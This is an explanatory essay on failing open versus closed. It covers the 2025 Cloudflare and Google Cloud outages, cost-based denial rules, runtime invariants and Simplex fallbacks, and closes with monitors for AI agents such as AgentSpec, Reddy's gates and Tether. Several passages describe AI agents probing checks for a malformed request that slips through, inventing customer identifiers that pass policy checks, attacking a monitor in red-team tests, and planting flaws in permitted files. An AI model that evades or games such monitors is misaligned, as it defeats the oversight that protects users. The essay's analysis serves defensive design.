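OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) added a new category in tenth place, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which groups 24 weaknesses, including failing open. The list draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP counts an application once for a given weakness, however often it occurs there. A digest under the same title, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), reports that the average rate for the new category was 2.95%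 of tested applications and the highest was 20.67%. It also gives 769,581 occurrences and 3,416 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

The figures don't measure how common failing open is, because they cover 24 weaknesses and failing open is only one of them. GCVE lists 129 vulnerabilities under CWE-636, the entry for failing open, including at least one withdrawn duplicate. This is probably an undercount. When MITRE created the entry in 2008, it noted that design flaws are hard to fix, so people rarely report them publicly. OWASP also cautions that its data mostly cover what the industry can test for automatically.

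MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 kinds of mistake, many of which have nothing to do with letting attackers in. They include errors that no code catches and attempts to use data that doesn't exist, either of which may stop a program. The list also includes catching all errors with one general branch, which is a reason to keep that branch for unforeseen errors. The category's accompanying advice is to fail closed and undo any half-finished transaction. But the same kinds of mistake caused three of the largest internet outages of 2025, in which working services refused almost all requests.

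### The case against always failing closed

Failing closed is safe only if blocking the operation is harmless, which isn't true of many systems. A hospital can't do without its drug pumps, and losing a payment network or an emergency phone line for an hour can injure people.

Each check that can block the whole system adds another way for the service to stop. If ten checks are each available 99.9% of the time, their outages are independent, and any one outage blocks the system, it will be blocked about 1% of the time, or 87 hours a year. One such check would block it for about nine hours. Defence in depth therefore reduces availability, an effect that the formulas for joint misses leave out. A tenth layer may add little protection, for the reasons given in the previous section, and still reduce availability about as much as the first.

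#### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, passing on requests and filtering out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. Site owners use the score to block unwanted bots. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Bots change quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

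At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the access permissions on a database (Prince, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025). The query that built the feature file didn't specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it returned many rows twice. Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes traffic on, normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200 to keep it from using too much memory. The new file exceeded that limit. The code that read the file reported an error, but the calling code assumed no error could occur, and the proxy crashed. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

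Finding the cause took hours. Engineers were upgrading the database in stages, so the file sent to the network every five minutes could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew because Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. By 14:30 the engineers had stopped the bad files and distributed an earlier good one, and most traffic was flowing. Everything was working again at 17:06.

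It seems unlikely that anyone at Cloudflare had decided that people should lose access to websites if the bot detector stopped working. The proxy failed closed because of an unhandled error. Other parts of the network responded differently to the same fault:

- Access, which checks the identity of people logging in to companies' internal applications, turned away most new logins. None of those users got through unchecked, and people who had already logged in could continue.
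- The email filter lost one source of information about senders and caught less spam for a while, but it kept delivering mail.
- An older version of the proxy stayed up and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score then turned away large numbers of real visitors, and customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

The first two are defensible choices for what they protect, but the third is dangerous. The zero meant only that the proxy had no score, but a rule that blocks every score below some limit also blocks zero. If the pump's software replaced a missing pressure reading with zero, the model would treat the patient as being in collapse and propose far more of the drug. A missing value needs a label that no program can mistake for a low number, such as "unknown", and every program that reads it needs a rule for that label.

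#### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, the company had a second outage while protecting customers from a newly published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were gradually enlarging the portion of each request that its firewall inspects when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool then, so they turned it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. Unlike the size increase, the shutdown of the tool reached every server within seconds.

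The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of code tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist. The older proxy then returned errors for every request that used the standard firewall rules. About 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. The faulty line had been there for years, but nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule of that type.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, arguing that systems always end up behaving in unexpected ways and operators need a way to change them while they run. That seems right, but emergency code rarely runs, so old bugs can survive in it. A team with a killswitch for each kind of rule should test each one before it is needed.

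#### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

At Google Cloud, a program called Service Control checks whether each request from customers' software is authorised and whether the customer is within its quota, the amount of use it is entitled to. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a business that depends on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

Google had added a new kind of quota check to Service Control on 29 May. It released the update region by region, but no policy used the new code yet, so the gradual release did not test it. On 12 June somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. The policy spread around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use the missing data, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

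Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a "red button" to switch off the new check, and 40 minutes into the incident they had applied it everywhere. The largest regions took up to about two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because many copies of the program restarted at once and overloaded the database. Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which relays Google's first analysis, describes the recovery as bypassing the offending quota check, which means the engineers made the check fail open by hand.

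Google now plans to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that the program can still serve requests if one check fails. Failing open is easy to defend for quota checks, since the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour. It is harder to defend for authorisation checks, because a stranger might read a company's files. Google's published plan doesn't distinguish between the two, but separating the parts would at least make it possible to treat them differently.

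The post about gptme recommends the opposite for quotas. According to its table of safe and dangerous behaviour, a rate limiter (which restricts how many requests a user may make) should reject all requests if its database goes down. That would be sensible for a small service that a flood of requests could destroy. On a network the size of Google's, it would cause a worldwide outage to prevent some overuse. The two recommendations apply the same principle to services that face different harms.

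None of the three incident reports includes an estimate of what would have got through if the failed check had let traffic pass. In June and November, it was probably nothing very serious. December is less clear, because the affected firewall was filtering out attacks on a critical flaw that its engineers had been rushing to block that week. The owner of a vulnerable site might have preferred 25 minutes of error pages to losing the firewall for that long.

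### Use the last good configuration first

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the second outage, identifies two places where the November fault could have been stopped. The code that read the feature file could have fallen back on valid defaults, though bot detection would have been slightly less up to date. If that failed, the proxy could have detected that the bot module had crashed and passed the traffic on with a rough classification. Either fallback would probably have spared nearly all customers.

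Cloudflare's first answer, in its December report, was to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" with failing open. The rule it finally adopted is more careful. According to its 2026 account of the finished work, a service that can't read a new configuration keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old configuration to use, the service fails open or closed, depending on whether its team decided in advance that serving traffic with reduced functions is better than not serving it. In December, Cloudflare also expected to let customers make this choice themselves for some services. That makes sense, because bots are a greater threat to a shop that sells concert tickets than to a local newspaper.

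Failing stale works well when the old configuration was tested in use and little has changed since, as with a feature file from five minutes ago. But failing stale can also amount to failing open. Suppose a hospital withdraws a nurse's authority to change doses, and the pump can't read the new staff list. If the pump keeps using the old list, it will go on accepting the nurse's changes. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results applies here. A last good configuration therefore needs an expiry date, and revocations should travel by a separate route that fails closed.

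The software's response should also depend on which data is stale. Yesterday's dose limits are probably still right for today's patient. A pressure reading from ten minutes ago is too old to justify a new dose, though it may be recent enough to justify keeping the current dose for a while.

Fallbacks of this kind limit the damage on each machine, and gradual release limits how many machines receive a bad file. In all three outages a change reached the whole network within seconds or minutes, so thousands of redundant servers suffered a common-cause failure. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, watches for errors and reverses a bad change automatically. The company says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. As Google's case shows, however, gradual release finds a fault only if something triggers the faulty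 code while the release is still small.

Failing closed can also shut out the people trying to make repairs. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems slowed its engineers' access to the tools they needed. In November, customers without an open session couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare test for human visitors that had also stopped working. The company has since built backup routes for authorising staff on 18 key services, and it rehearsed them with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. These routes still check who is asking, without depending on the network that may have failed.

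### When to deny: a rule from costs

Cloudflare tells teams to decide case by case but doesn't explain how. A simple calculation helps. Let q be the probability that the waiting action is harmful, given all the information the software has, including that the check failed. Let H be the loss from allowing a harmful action and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. In this simple version, correct decisions have zero loss.

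Allowing the action has an expected cost of qH. Denying it has an expected cost of (1 − q)B. Denial is cheaper when

qH > (1 − q)B, which is the same as q > B / (B + H)

If wrongly allowing a dose is 200 times as bad as wrongly blocking one, then setting B = 1 gives H = 200 and a threshold of 1/201, or about 0.5%. The pump should refuse any change that has more than about a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful. Because only the ratio of H to B matters, a hospital can set the threshold by judging how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one injury, without putting a price on the injury.

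For a bot filter, B may be larger than H. If turning away a real visitor is five times as bad as admitting a bot, then B = 5, H = 1 and the threshold is 83%. A filter that had lost its model should therefore let all requests through, even if half of them came from bots. For a login page that guards medical records, H is so large that hardly any value of q would justify opening.

#### Why a failed check is itself evidence

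The ordinary rate of harmful actions can be used for q if the check failed for a reason unrelated to the proposal, such as a loose power cable. If one in 1,000 of the pump model's proposals is dangerous, q is then 0.1%, which is below the threshold of 0.5%, so the rule favours letting unchecked proposals through.

But strange data can cause both a bad proposal and a crash. Suppose the check crashes on 1% of dangerous proposals and 0.01% of harmless ones. Out of a million proposals, 1,000 are dangerous, and the check crashes on 10 of them. It also crashes on about 100 of the 999,000 harmless ones. So when the check crashes, the chance that the proposal is dangerous is 10 in 110, or 9.1%, which is 91 times the ordinary rate and far above the threshold. The software usually can't determine at the time whether a cable or the data caused the crash, so it is prudent to assume the data did.

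An adversary raises q further. If a system fails open, anything that crashes the check becomes a way around it, and attackers will look for ways to crash it, as in MITRE's example of the flooded switch. An AI agent that is trying hard to finish a task could also learn that a certain malformed request always goes through. The rate of harmful actions in normal operation is then a poor estimate of the rate among failed checks. This is the strongest argument for denying by default wherever somebody may be trying to get past the check, even if past failures were all innocent.

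#### Why the answer changes with time

B rises as an outage continues. Refusing one change to the pump's rate does little harm, because a patient seldom needs a different dose within a minute. After an hour of refusals, the patient may need a very different dose from the one the pump is delivering, and another refusal then does a lot of harm.

Suppose the loss from refusing the next proposal is roughly 1 in the first minute, 2 in the second, and so on, while H stays at 200.

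| Minute of the block | Cost of refusing once more (B) | Deny if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 9.1% |
| 60 | 60 | 23% |

With q at 9.1%, refusal is clearly right at first but stops being the better choice after about 20 minutes. In general, this happens when B reaches H × q / (1 − q), which here is 200 × 0.1 = 20.

The pump must have a third option before the 21st minute, because by then refusing an unchecked dose and accepting it are both bad. The harm from refusing has risen from about 1 in the first minute to about 20, and the harm from accepting is about 18 (9.1% of 200). Although accepting is slightly less harmful at that point, it doesn't follow that the pump should start accepting unchecked doses.

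All these numbers are guesses, and the time limit is sensitive to them. If wrongly allowing a dose is only 50 times as bad as one early refusal, allowing the dose becomes the better choice after five minutes. If it is 1,000 times as bad, that happens after 100 minutes. The first decision is much less sensitive, because the threshold in the first minute stays between 0.1% and 2% across that range, well below 9.1%. A hospital can therefore be confident about refusing immediately but should be cautious about how long it keeps refusing.

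The consequences also depend on the action. If an AI agent's gate stops working, the software might still let the agent read public web pages, where H is small, but block it from deleting files or sending money. Somebody must list these exceptions in advance, and the code that applies them must not depend on the broken gate. Refusing every action is simpler to verify, which is a good reason to prefer it when the agent can wait.

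### The pump during a failed check

At 02:10 the monitor crashes while checking a proposed rate increase from 6.0 to 6.4 millilitres an hour. No approval arrives, so the motor controller does not make the change and keeps the rate at 6.0. An alarm alerts the nurse that the pump is holding its rate and gives the reason.

The pump has failed stale, so the rate it holds has to be a good one, and the latest approved rate may not be. If the pressure line began to clog at 01:50, the monitor could have approved several small increases based on false readings before it crashed. A better choice is the last rate in effect while every check was working and the arm cuff agreed with the pressure line. The motor controller should store that rate and the time, so that it doesn't depend on the crashed monitor. Moving from the current rate to the stored one may be a large change for the patient, so the doctor's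 order should state how fast the pump may make it.

The hospital sets the limit for holding at five minutes, the shortest of the three estimates above. The motor controller times this on its own clock, since a crashed monitor can't be relied on to do it. Meanwhile the monitor may restart and try to reload its rules. It should wait a little longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation in the wait. Google's program lacked this precaution when its copies all restarted together. If the newest rule file causes another crash, the monitor should go back to the previous one.

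If the checks are still not working at 02:15, the pump switches to the fallback controller, provided that a reliable pressure reading is available. If the pressure readings are in doubt, the fallback controller has no better information than the model had, so the nurse makes the decision.

If instead the monitor recovers at 02:13, it should discard the proposals accumulated since 02:10. The model based each one on the patient's condition at the time and assumed that the pump had carried out the previous one.

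## Writing invariants and checking them at every step

Even a gate that never crashes protects the patient only as well as its invariants, the rules it checks. Some sensible requirements can't serve as invariants because a runtime monitor can check only what the pump has done so far and what the model now proposes. It can't check requirements that depend on what will happen later or on what the model would have proposed for another patient.

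### Which rules a monitor can check

A rule is a *safety property* if a run breaks it exactly when some finite beginning of that run already does. If σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps, then

σ breaks the rule ⇔ σ[..i] breaks the rule for some i

"The rate never exceeds 10 millilitres an hour" is a safety property. A run violates it at the moment the rate first goes above 10, and nothing the pump does afterwards can undo the violation. The monitor therefore needs only the history so far to check the property, and it can block a step that would violate it.

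No finite part of a run can show that the rule "every alarm is eventually answered" has been broken, because even if an alarm has been ringing for an hour, a nurse may still answer it in the next minute. Rules that any finite history could still go on to satisfy are called *liveness properties*. Adding a deadline makes the rule checkable, because "every alarm is answered within three minutes" is broken as soon as an alarm goes unanswered for longer than that. Schneider makes the same point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) about programs that share a resource. No monitor can enforce the rule that no program waits forever, but a maximum waiting time is a safety property.

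A deadline lets the monitor detect a violation, but the monitor may still be unable to prevent one, because it can't stop time from passing. If the monitor has to enforce a rule, engineers should word the rule to restrict something the monitor controls. The pump's monitor controls the rate, so it can enforce "the rate never rises on a reading more than two minutes old". It can't enforce "the last pressure reading is never more than two minutes old", because readings age by themselves.

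Checking other requirements means comparing one run with another. Suppose the hospital requires that doses not depend on the patient's insurer. A single run can't show a violation, because a violation depends on what the model would have proposed for an otherwise identical patient with a different insurer. Schneider proves that a monitor watching one run at a time can't enforce this kind of rule exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule that implies it, such as never letting the model read the insurer's name.

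### Stopping, dropping and inserting actions

Schneider describes monitors for safety properties as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states, which record the relevant history of the program's execution, and a list of permitted moves from each state. Every step of the program must match a permitted move, which determines the next state. If no move matches, the automaton stops the program before the step takes effect.

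In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read yet", where the program may do anything. Reading a file moves it to "file read", where the program may not send messages.

Several such monitors can enforce their rules at the same time, because forbidding more executions never breaks a safety property. Different teams can therefore write invariants separately. For the same reason, a monitor that permits nothing satisfies every safety property, so a perfect record of preventing violations is little evidence that a monitor is useful unless we also know how much useful work it allowed.

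Stopping the whole run would be wrong for this pump because suddenly cutting off the drug is dangerous. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, analyse monitors that can do more than stop a program. A suppression automaton drops a forbidden action and lets the program continue, an insertion automaton adds actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both. For instance, if a program must release a shared resource within ten steps, an insertion automaton can release it when the limit is reached. The pump's monitor could drop a bad proposal and keep the current rate, or replace a proposal of 12 with 10.

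Bauer and colleagues say that a monitor enforces a rule *precisely* if its output always obeys the rule and it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. *Conservative* enforcement drops the second condition, so the monitor may change runs that already obey the rule.

A monitor can insert only actions it is able to carry out. It can't sign a document without the signer's private key, and the pump's monitor can't answer an alarm on the nurse's behalf. Inserted actions also need checking, because they can break other rules. For example, if a monitor responds to a lost pressure reading by cutting the rate from 9 to 4, it violates a rule against sudden changes.

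### Five minutes at the pump

A second patient's order contains three invariants:

1. The rate never exceeds 10 millilitres an hour.
2. The rate changes by at most 20% a minute.
3. The rate never rises if the last pressure reading is more than two minutes old.

The first rule needs no memory. The second needs the present rate, r, and the third needs the age of the last reading, a, in minutes. Those two numbers are the monitor's whole state. With one proposal a minute, it accepts a proposed rate p only if

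p ≤ 10, and 0.8r ≤ p ≤ 1.2r, and (p ≤ r or a ≤ 2)

In the following run, the pressure line stops sending readings after 10:02.

| Time | Present rate (r) | Age of reading (a) | Rates permitted | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | 6.0 | 0 | 4.8 to 7.2 | 7.0 | Accept |
| 10:02 | 7.0 | 0 | 5.6 to 8.4 | 8.2 | Accept |
| 10:03 | 8.2 | 1 | 6.56 to 9.84 | 9.0 | Accept |
| 10:04 | 9.0 | 2 | 7.2 to 10 | 9.6 | Accept |
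| 10:05 | 9.6 | 3 | 7.68 to 9.6 | 9.8 | Refuse |

The last proposal is below 10 and raises the rate by only 2%, but the reading is three minutes old, so the proposal breaks the third rule. The monitor rejects it and the rate stays at 9.6. A proposal to lower the rate to 9.0 would have passed.

Checking every step is enough to protect a run of any length. If the pump's rate starts at or below 10 and no accepted change takes it above 10, it never exceeds 10, as long as nothing else can change the rate.

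### Where the rules come from

Engineers get many invariants from hazard analysis, which starts with a harm and works back to the actions that could cause it. One widely used method, system-theoretic process analysis, examines four ways a control action can be dangerous: the system fails to provide it, provides it when it shouldn't, provides it at the wrong time, or provides it for too short or too long a time. Raising the rate based on an old reading is an example of the second and leads to the third invariant above.

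The same analysis shows that the order also needs a minimum rate. All three invariants would let the model cut the rate by 20% every minute. Starting from 6.0, the rate would then fall to about 0.6 in ten minutes, which could be as dangerous for this patient as an overdose.

Laws and regulations are another source of invariants, but somebody has to translate them into conditions that a program can evaluate. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a language for writing such rules and describe having OpenAI's o1 model write some of them. When o1 translated a traffic law that limits cars to 30 kilometres an hour in fog or rain, its rule applied the limit only in the fast lane.

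*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the extraction of rules from regulations as still at an early stage. It also reports that when GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language, 96.1% of the results were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, but mistranslation remains a danger with better ones because a monitor will enforce a mistranslated rule without raising an error.

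A third method is to mine rules from records of past operation. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed around 2000, records the values of a program's variables over many runs and tests them against a long list of simple patterns, such as "x is never negative" or "x is at most y". It discards a pattern at the first counterexample and reports those that survive and are unlikely to have done so by chance. From the pump's records, such a tool might detect that the rate never exceeded 9.4, which could be a useful limit. It might also detect that the rate never rose between two and four in the morning, which could simply reflect how the night staff worked.

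A mined rule that has held in 3,000 independent cases may still fail as often as once in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it could fail daily on a pump that handles 1,440 proposals a day. A doctor should therefore review mined rules before the monitor enforces them.

### How the rules fail

The simplest failure is that nobody wrote the rule, as with the missing minimum rate. A rule can also be wrong in a situation its author didn't consider. If a nurse stops the pump to change a syringe, the second invariant will prevent it from ever starting again, because 20% of zero is zero.

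A correct rule can still fail when the sensor data is wrong. The third invariant checks how old a reading is but not whether it is accurate, so a partly blocked line that sends a false reading every minute satisfies it. The order could also require the pressure line and the arm cuff to roughly agree before the rate may rise.

An approved action can also become unsafe before it is carried out. Suppose the monitor approves a rise from 9.0 to 9.6, and a moment later a nurse lowers the rate to 6.0 by hand. If the motor controller then applies the approved rate, the rate jumps by 60%. Making approvals expire after ten seconds makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A better approval includes the rate at the time of the check, and the motor controller rejects it if the rate has changed since.

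Finally, a series of changes can cause harm even when each change is harmless on its own. In the run above, the rate rose by 60% in four minutes, although every accepted change obeyed all three rules. A fourth rule could forbid rates more than 50% above the lowest rate of the past ten minutes. It would have set the limit at 9.0 and blocked the rise to 9.6 at 10:04. To enforce this rule, the monitor must store the past ten minutes of rates instead of only the current one.

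### Rules for AI agents

For an AI agent, a step is usually a call to a software tool, such as one that runs a program, changes a booking or sends a file. Three recent systems check these calls and differ mainly in how much information the monitor uses.

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user to confirm. The response can also be to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider. AgentSpec allows anything that no rule forbids, so it isn't default-deny as a whole, but a single rule can be. For example, one rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet.

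*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes checks that also use the current contents of a database. The paper uses a simulated airline whose booking tools accept any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With a small model as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. The paper's four "gates" are short programs that inspect each proposed change. For instance, one looks up the fare, booking time and insurance before a cancellation, and blocks the cancellation if the policy doesn't allow it.

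Neither system is built to follow data through a series of actions. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that type commands into a computer. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list into the report file and then uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but only the third leaks the list. Tether gives each file a label, ranging from public to secret, and passes the label on whenever data move. It therefore allows the first upload and blocks the second, even if the list went through several temporary files before reaching the report.

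A command's text often doesn't show what the command will do. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records which files it reads and writes. If the policy permits everything that happened, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both. This also narrows the gap between check and action, because the monitor checks the command's actual effects.

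The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy for runs of any length, including that secret data never leave the machine. The proofs depend on Tether correctly identifying what each command did. The researchers tested that part by generating many ways of moving the same data and by having another AI agent attack the system. The attacker succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third version.

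| System | Tests | Violations | Effect on useful work | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues | 750 risky coding requests, household robot tasks, 8 driving scenarios | Caught over 90% of risky programs, all hazardous robot tasks and all 8 traffic violations | Robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions |
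| Gates, by Reddy and colleagues | 50 airline tasks, five attempts each | Best gate made 161 correct blocks and no wrong ones | Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with gpt-4o-mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% with gpt-5.2 | No extra model calls; time not reported |
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Recordings of 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs | Blocked all 344 attacks | Interrupted 4.7% of harmless runs | Tracing slowed the experiments; amount not reported |

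AgentSpec's results come mostly from rules that its designers wrote using the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The results show that AgentSpec can express such rules, but not that a team would think of the right ones beforehand. In the coding tests, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless on inspection. Rules written by o1 caught 87% of risky programs but often ignored context. For example, when o1 was told to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

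The most surprising result is that the gates raised task success even though they block actions. In this benchmark, a forbidden change usually leaves a permanent error in the final database, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to do the task properly. In one task, a customer lied to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, because the gate checked the booking record instead of the customer's story. Without gates, agents succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

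The gain with gpt-4o-mini appeared again in a second set of 750 attempts, but the gain with gpt-5.2 rests on a single set of 250. Newer models have overtaken both models. Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. The gate for baggage rules was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Adding gates brought no improvement on a retail benchmark whose tools already refuse forbidden requests. Reddy and colleagues also made their gates fail-open, which may be tolerable in an experiment but would be a poor choice for a drug pump.

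Tether's perfect score covers only attacks that it can trace. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require judging the meaning of what the agent wrote, which no rule about files and networks can do. Many other runs use databases or background processes. Tether can block these outright but can't yet follow data through them. The researchers also refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar runs.

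A false-alarm rate of 4.7% may be too high for everyday use. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would interrupt about 47 harmless runs for every attack it stopped. About two-thirds of the false alarms involved unrequested changes to protected files, which an owner might want to know about anyway. Others came from broad searches that opened secret files along with other files.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

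*Action-level safety* is the share of unsafe actions that a monitor stops. *Task-level safety* is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. A monitor that blocks every action scores 100% on action-level safety and zero on task-level safety.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats the gap between the two as the most important finding on enforcement. The figures come from *The Verifier Tax*, in which Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two fairly small open models on 165 airline and retail tasks, three times each. In one arrangement, the model also checked each proposed action against the written policy. In the retail tasks, the larger model intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals. The agent reached the right final result in 21.5% of tasks, but did so without a violation in only 0.6%.

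Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this and opened an account. An audit found invented data in 93.7% of the larger model's retail runs. The 94.1% interception rate is very unlikely to have covered these identifiers, because the checker was a language model reading text and had no reliable way to trace where an identifier came from.

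The survey's explanation is that agents look for other unsafe routes after a block, but Sah and colleagues' results give this only limited support. The agents safely completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks without a checker, depending on the model and the type of task, and between 0% and 4.7% with the policy checker. The checker didn't cause the poor results, though it at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process. More likely, these agents rarely found a permitted way to finish, whether or not something blocked a forbidden one. The survey rates the evidence as very low because it comes from one study in a narrow setting.

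The airline gates are consistent with this finding. Reddy and colleagues counted a task as successful if the final database was right, without auditing every step, so some of their successes might count as unsafe by the stricter measure. But Sah and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a fixed program that rejects any identifier that didn't appear in earlier tool results. This is an ordinary invariant that relies on a record of earlier steps, as Tether's labels do.

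Another remedy is to steer the agent towards a permitted action. The survey describes a system called Agent-C that does this while the model is still writing its request, much as an edit automaton replaces a forbidden action. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The pump has the same two levels. Each refusal after 10:05 is safe under the rules, but the pump's task is to keep the patient's blood pressure in a safe range all night.

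### The objection from context

Critics of fixed rules say that the right action depends on circumstances that no rule can list. Wang and colleagues themselves give the example of sending $100 to Bob, which is routine if Bob is the user's son but a mistake if the agent has picked a new colleague with the same name. A patient in severe shock might need 14 millilitres an hour, and the limit of 10 would block that life-saving dose. Programmers can add exceptions, but each one makes the rules harder to verify and gives an attacker another condition to fake.

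Defenders reply that rules are meant to limit the worst action, not to find the best one. Under the pump's first two invariants, a rate of 6.0 millilitres an hour can rise no faster than to 7.2, then 8.64, then 10. Even a hostile model could therefore deliver at most 0.76 millilitres of the drug in the next five minutes, compared with 0.5 at the unchanged rate. Without the rules, a motor capable of 1,000 millilitres an hour could deliver 83 in that time.

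That reply is convincing for harms that the rules cover, as long as a doctor considers the worst permitted outcome tolerable. It also suggests that a doctor can examine the patient who needs 14 and raise the limit, which the model has no authority to change. The rule can stay simple because the doctor takes the context into account.

A language model can also judge the context. Sistla and colleagues tested this on the same recordings with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a model reviews each command. By default, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of harmless runs. When the researchers gave it their policy as text, it interrupted 3.5% of harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but caught 89.2% of the attacks. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether found by running the scripts.

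Fixed rules are therefore the better choice where a violation is severe and a program can recognise it. They offer little protection when the type of action is permitted but its content is harmful. For example, an agent repairing a shop's website can plant a security flaw in a file it is allowed to edit, without breaking any rule about files or networks.

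## Handing over from a learned controller to a simple verified one

When a rule blocks a dangerous action, the machine still needs something safe to do instead. The pump can hold its present rate for a few minutes. But a car heading for a stopped lorry has to slow down, and refusing the learned model's commands one after another won't slow it, so another program has to brake.

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

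- a high-performance controller, such as a learned model, which nobody can verify and which is normally in charge;
- a fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify;
- a monitor, which determines at each step which of the two controls the machine.

The fallback doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples.

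The monitor has the hardest task. If the unverified program only sorted lists, a monitor could check that each list was in order and, if it wasn't, sort it again with a slower, reliable method. A steering command can't be checked this way, because whether it is acceptable depends on where the car will be afterwards and whether the brakes can still stop it from there.

### The last moment to switch

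The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which no accident has happened yet. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, 10 metres from a stationary lorry, has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

Suppose the brakes take effect after a delay τ and then slow the car at a constant rate a. From speed v, the car needs

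vτ + v²/(2a)

metres to stop. At v = 20 m/s, with τ = 0.3 s and a = 6 m/s², this is 6 + 33.3, or 39.3 metres.

Now suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds whether the gap is at least 39.3 metres. At one check the gap is 39.4 metres, so the learned model stays in control. By the next check the car has travelled 2 metres and the gap is 37.4 metres. The monitor switches at once, but the car has 1.9 metres less than it needs to stop, and it hits the lorry at almost 5 m/s. The monitor should therefore have switched at 41.3 metres. Even that isn't enough if the model accelerates the car between checks. At 3 m/s², the car would reach 20.3 m/s by the next check, so the monitor would have to switch at about 42.4 metres.

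The monitor has to test the state that the proposed action would lead to. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines the Simplex rule as letting the action through if the predicted next state is safe and switching to the backup otherwise. If the present state is recoverable and every accepted action leads to another recoverable state, the backup can always take over safely.

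Few machines have a recoverable region that can be described by a formula as simple as the one for braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a method that doesn't require engineers to map the region beforehand. The monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's proposed action would lead to, then simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the action only if the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in a set of states that the fallback never leaves. For the car, such a state could be standing still behind the lorry.

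The pump also has a recoverable region, because drug already in the patient's blood keeps acting after the fallback lowers the rate, much as the car keeps moving before the brakes take effect.

### A pendulum and a rover

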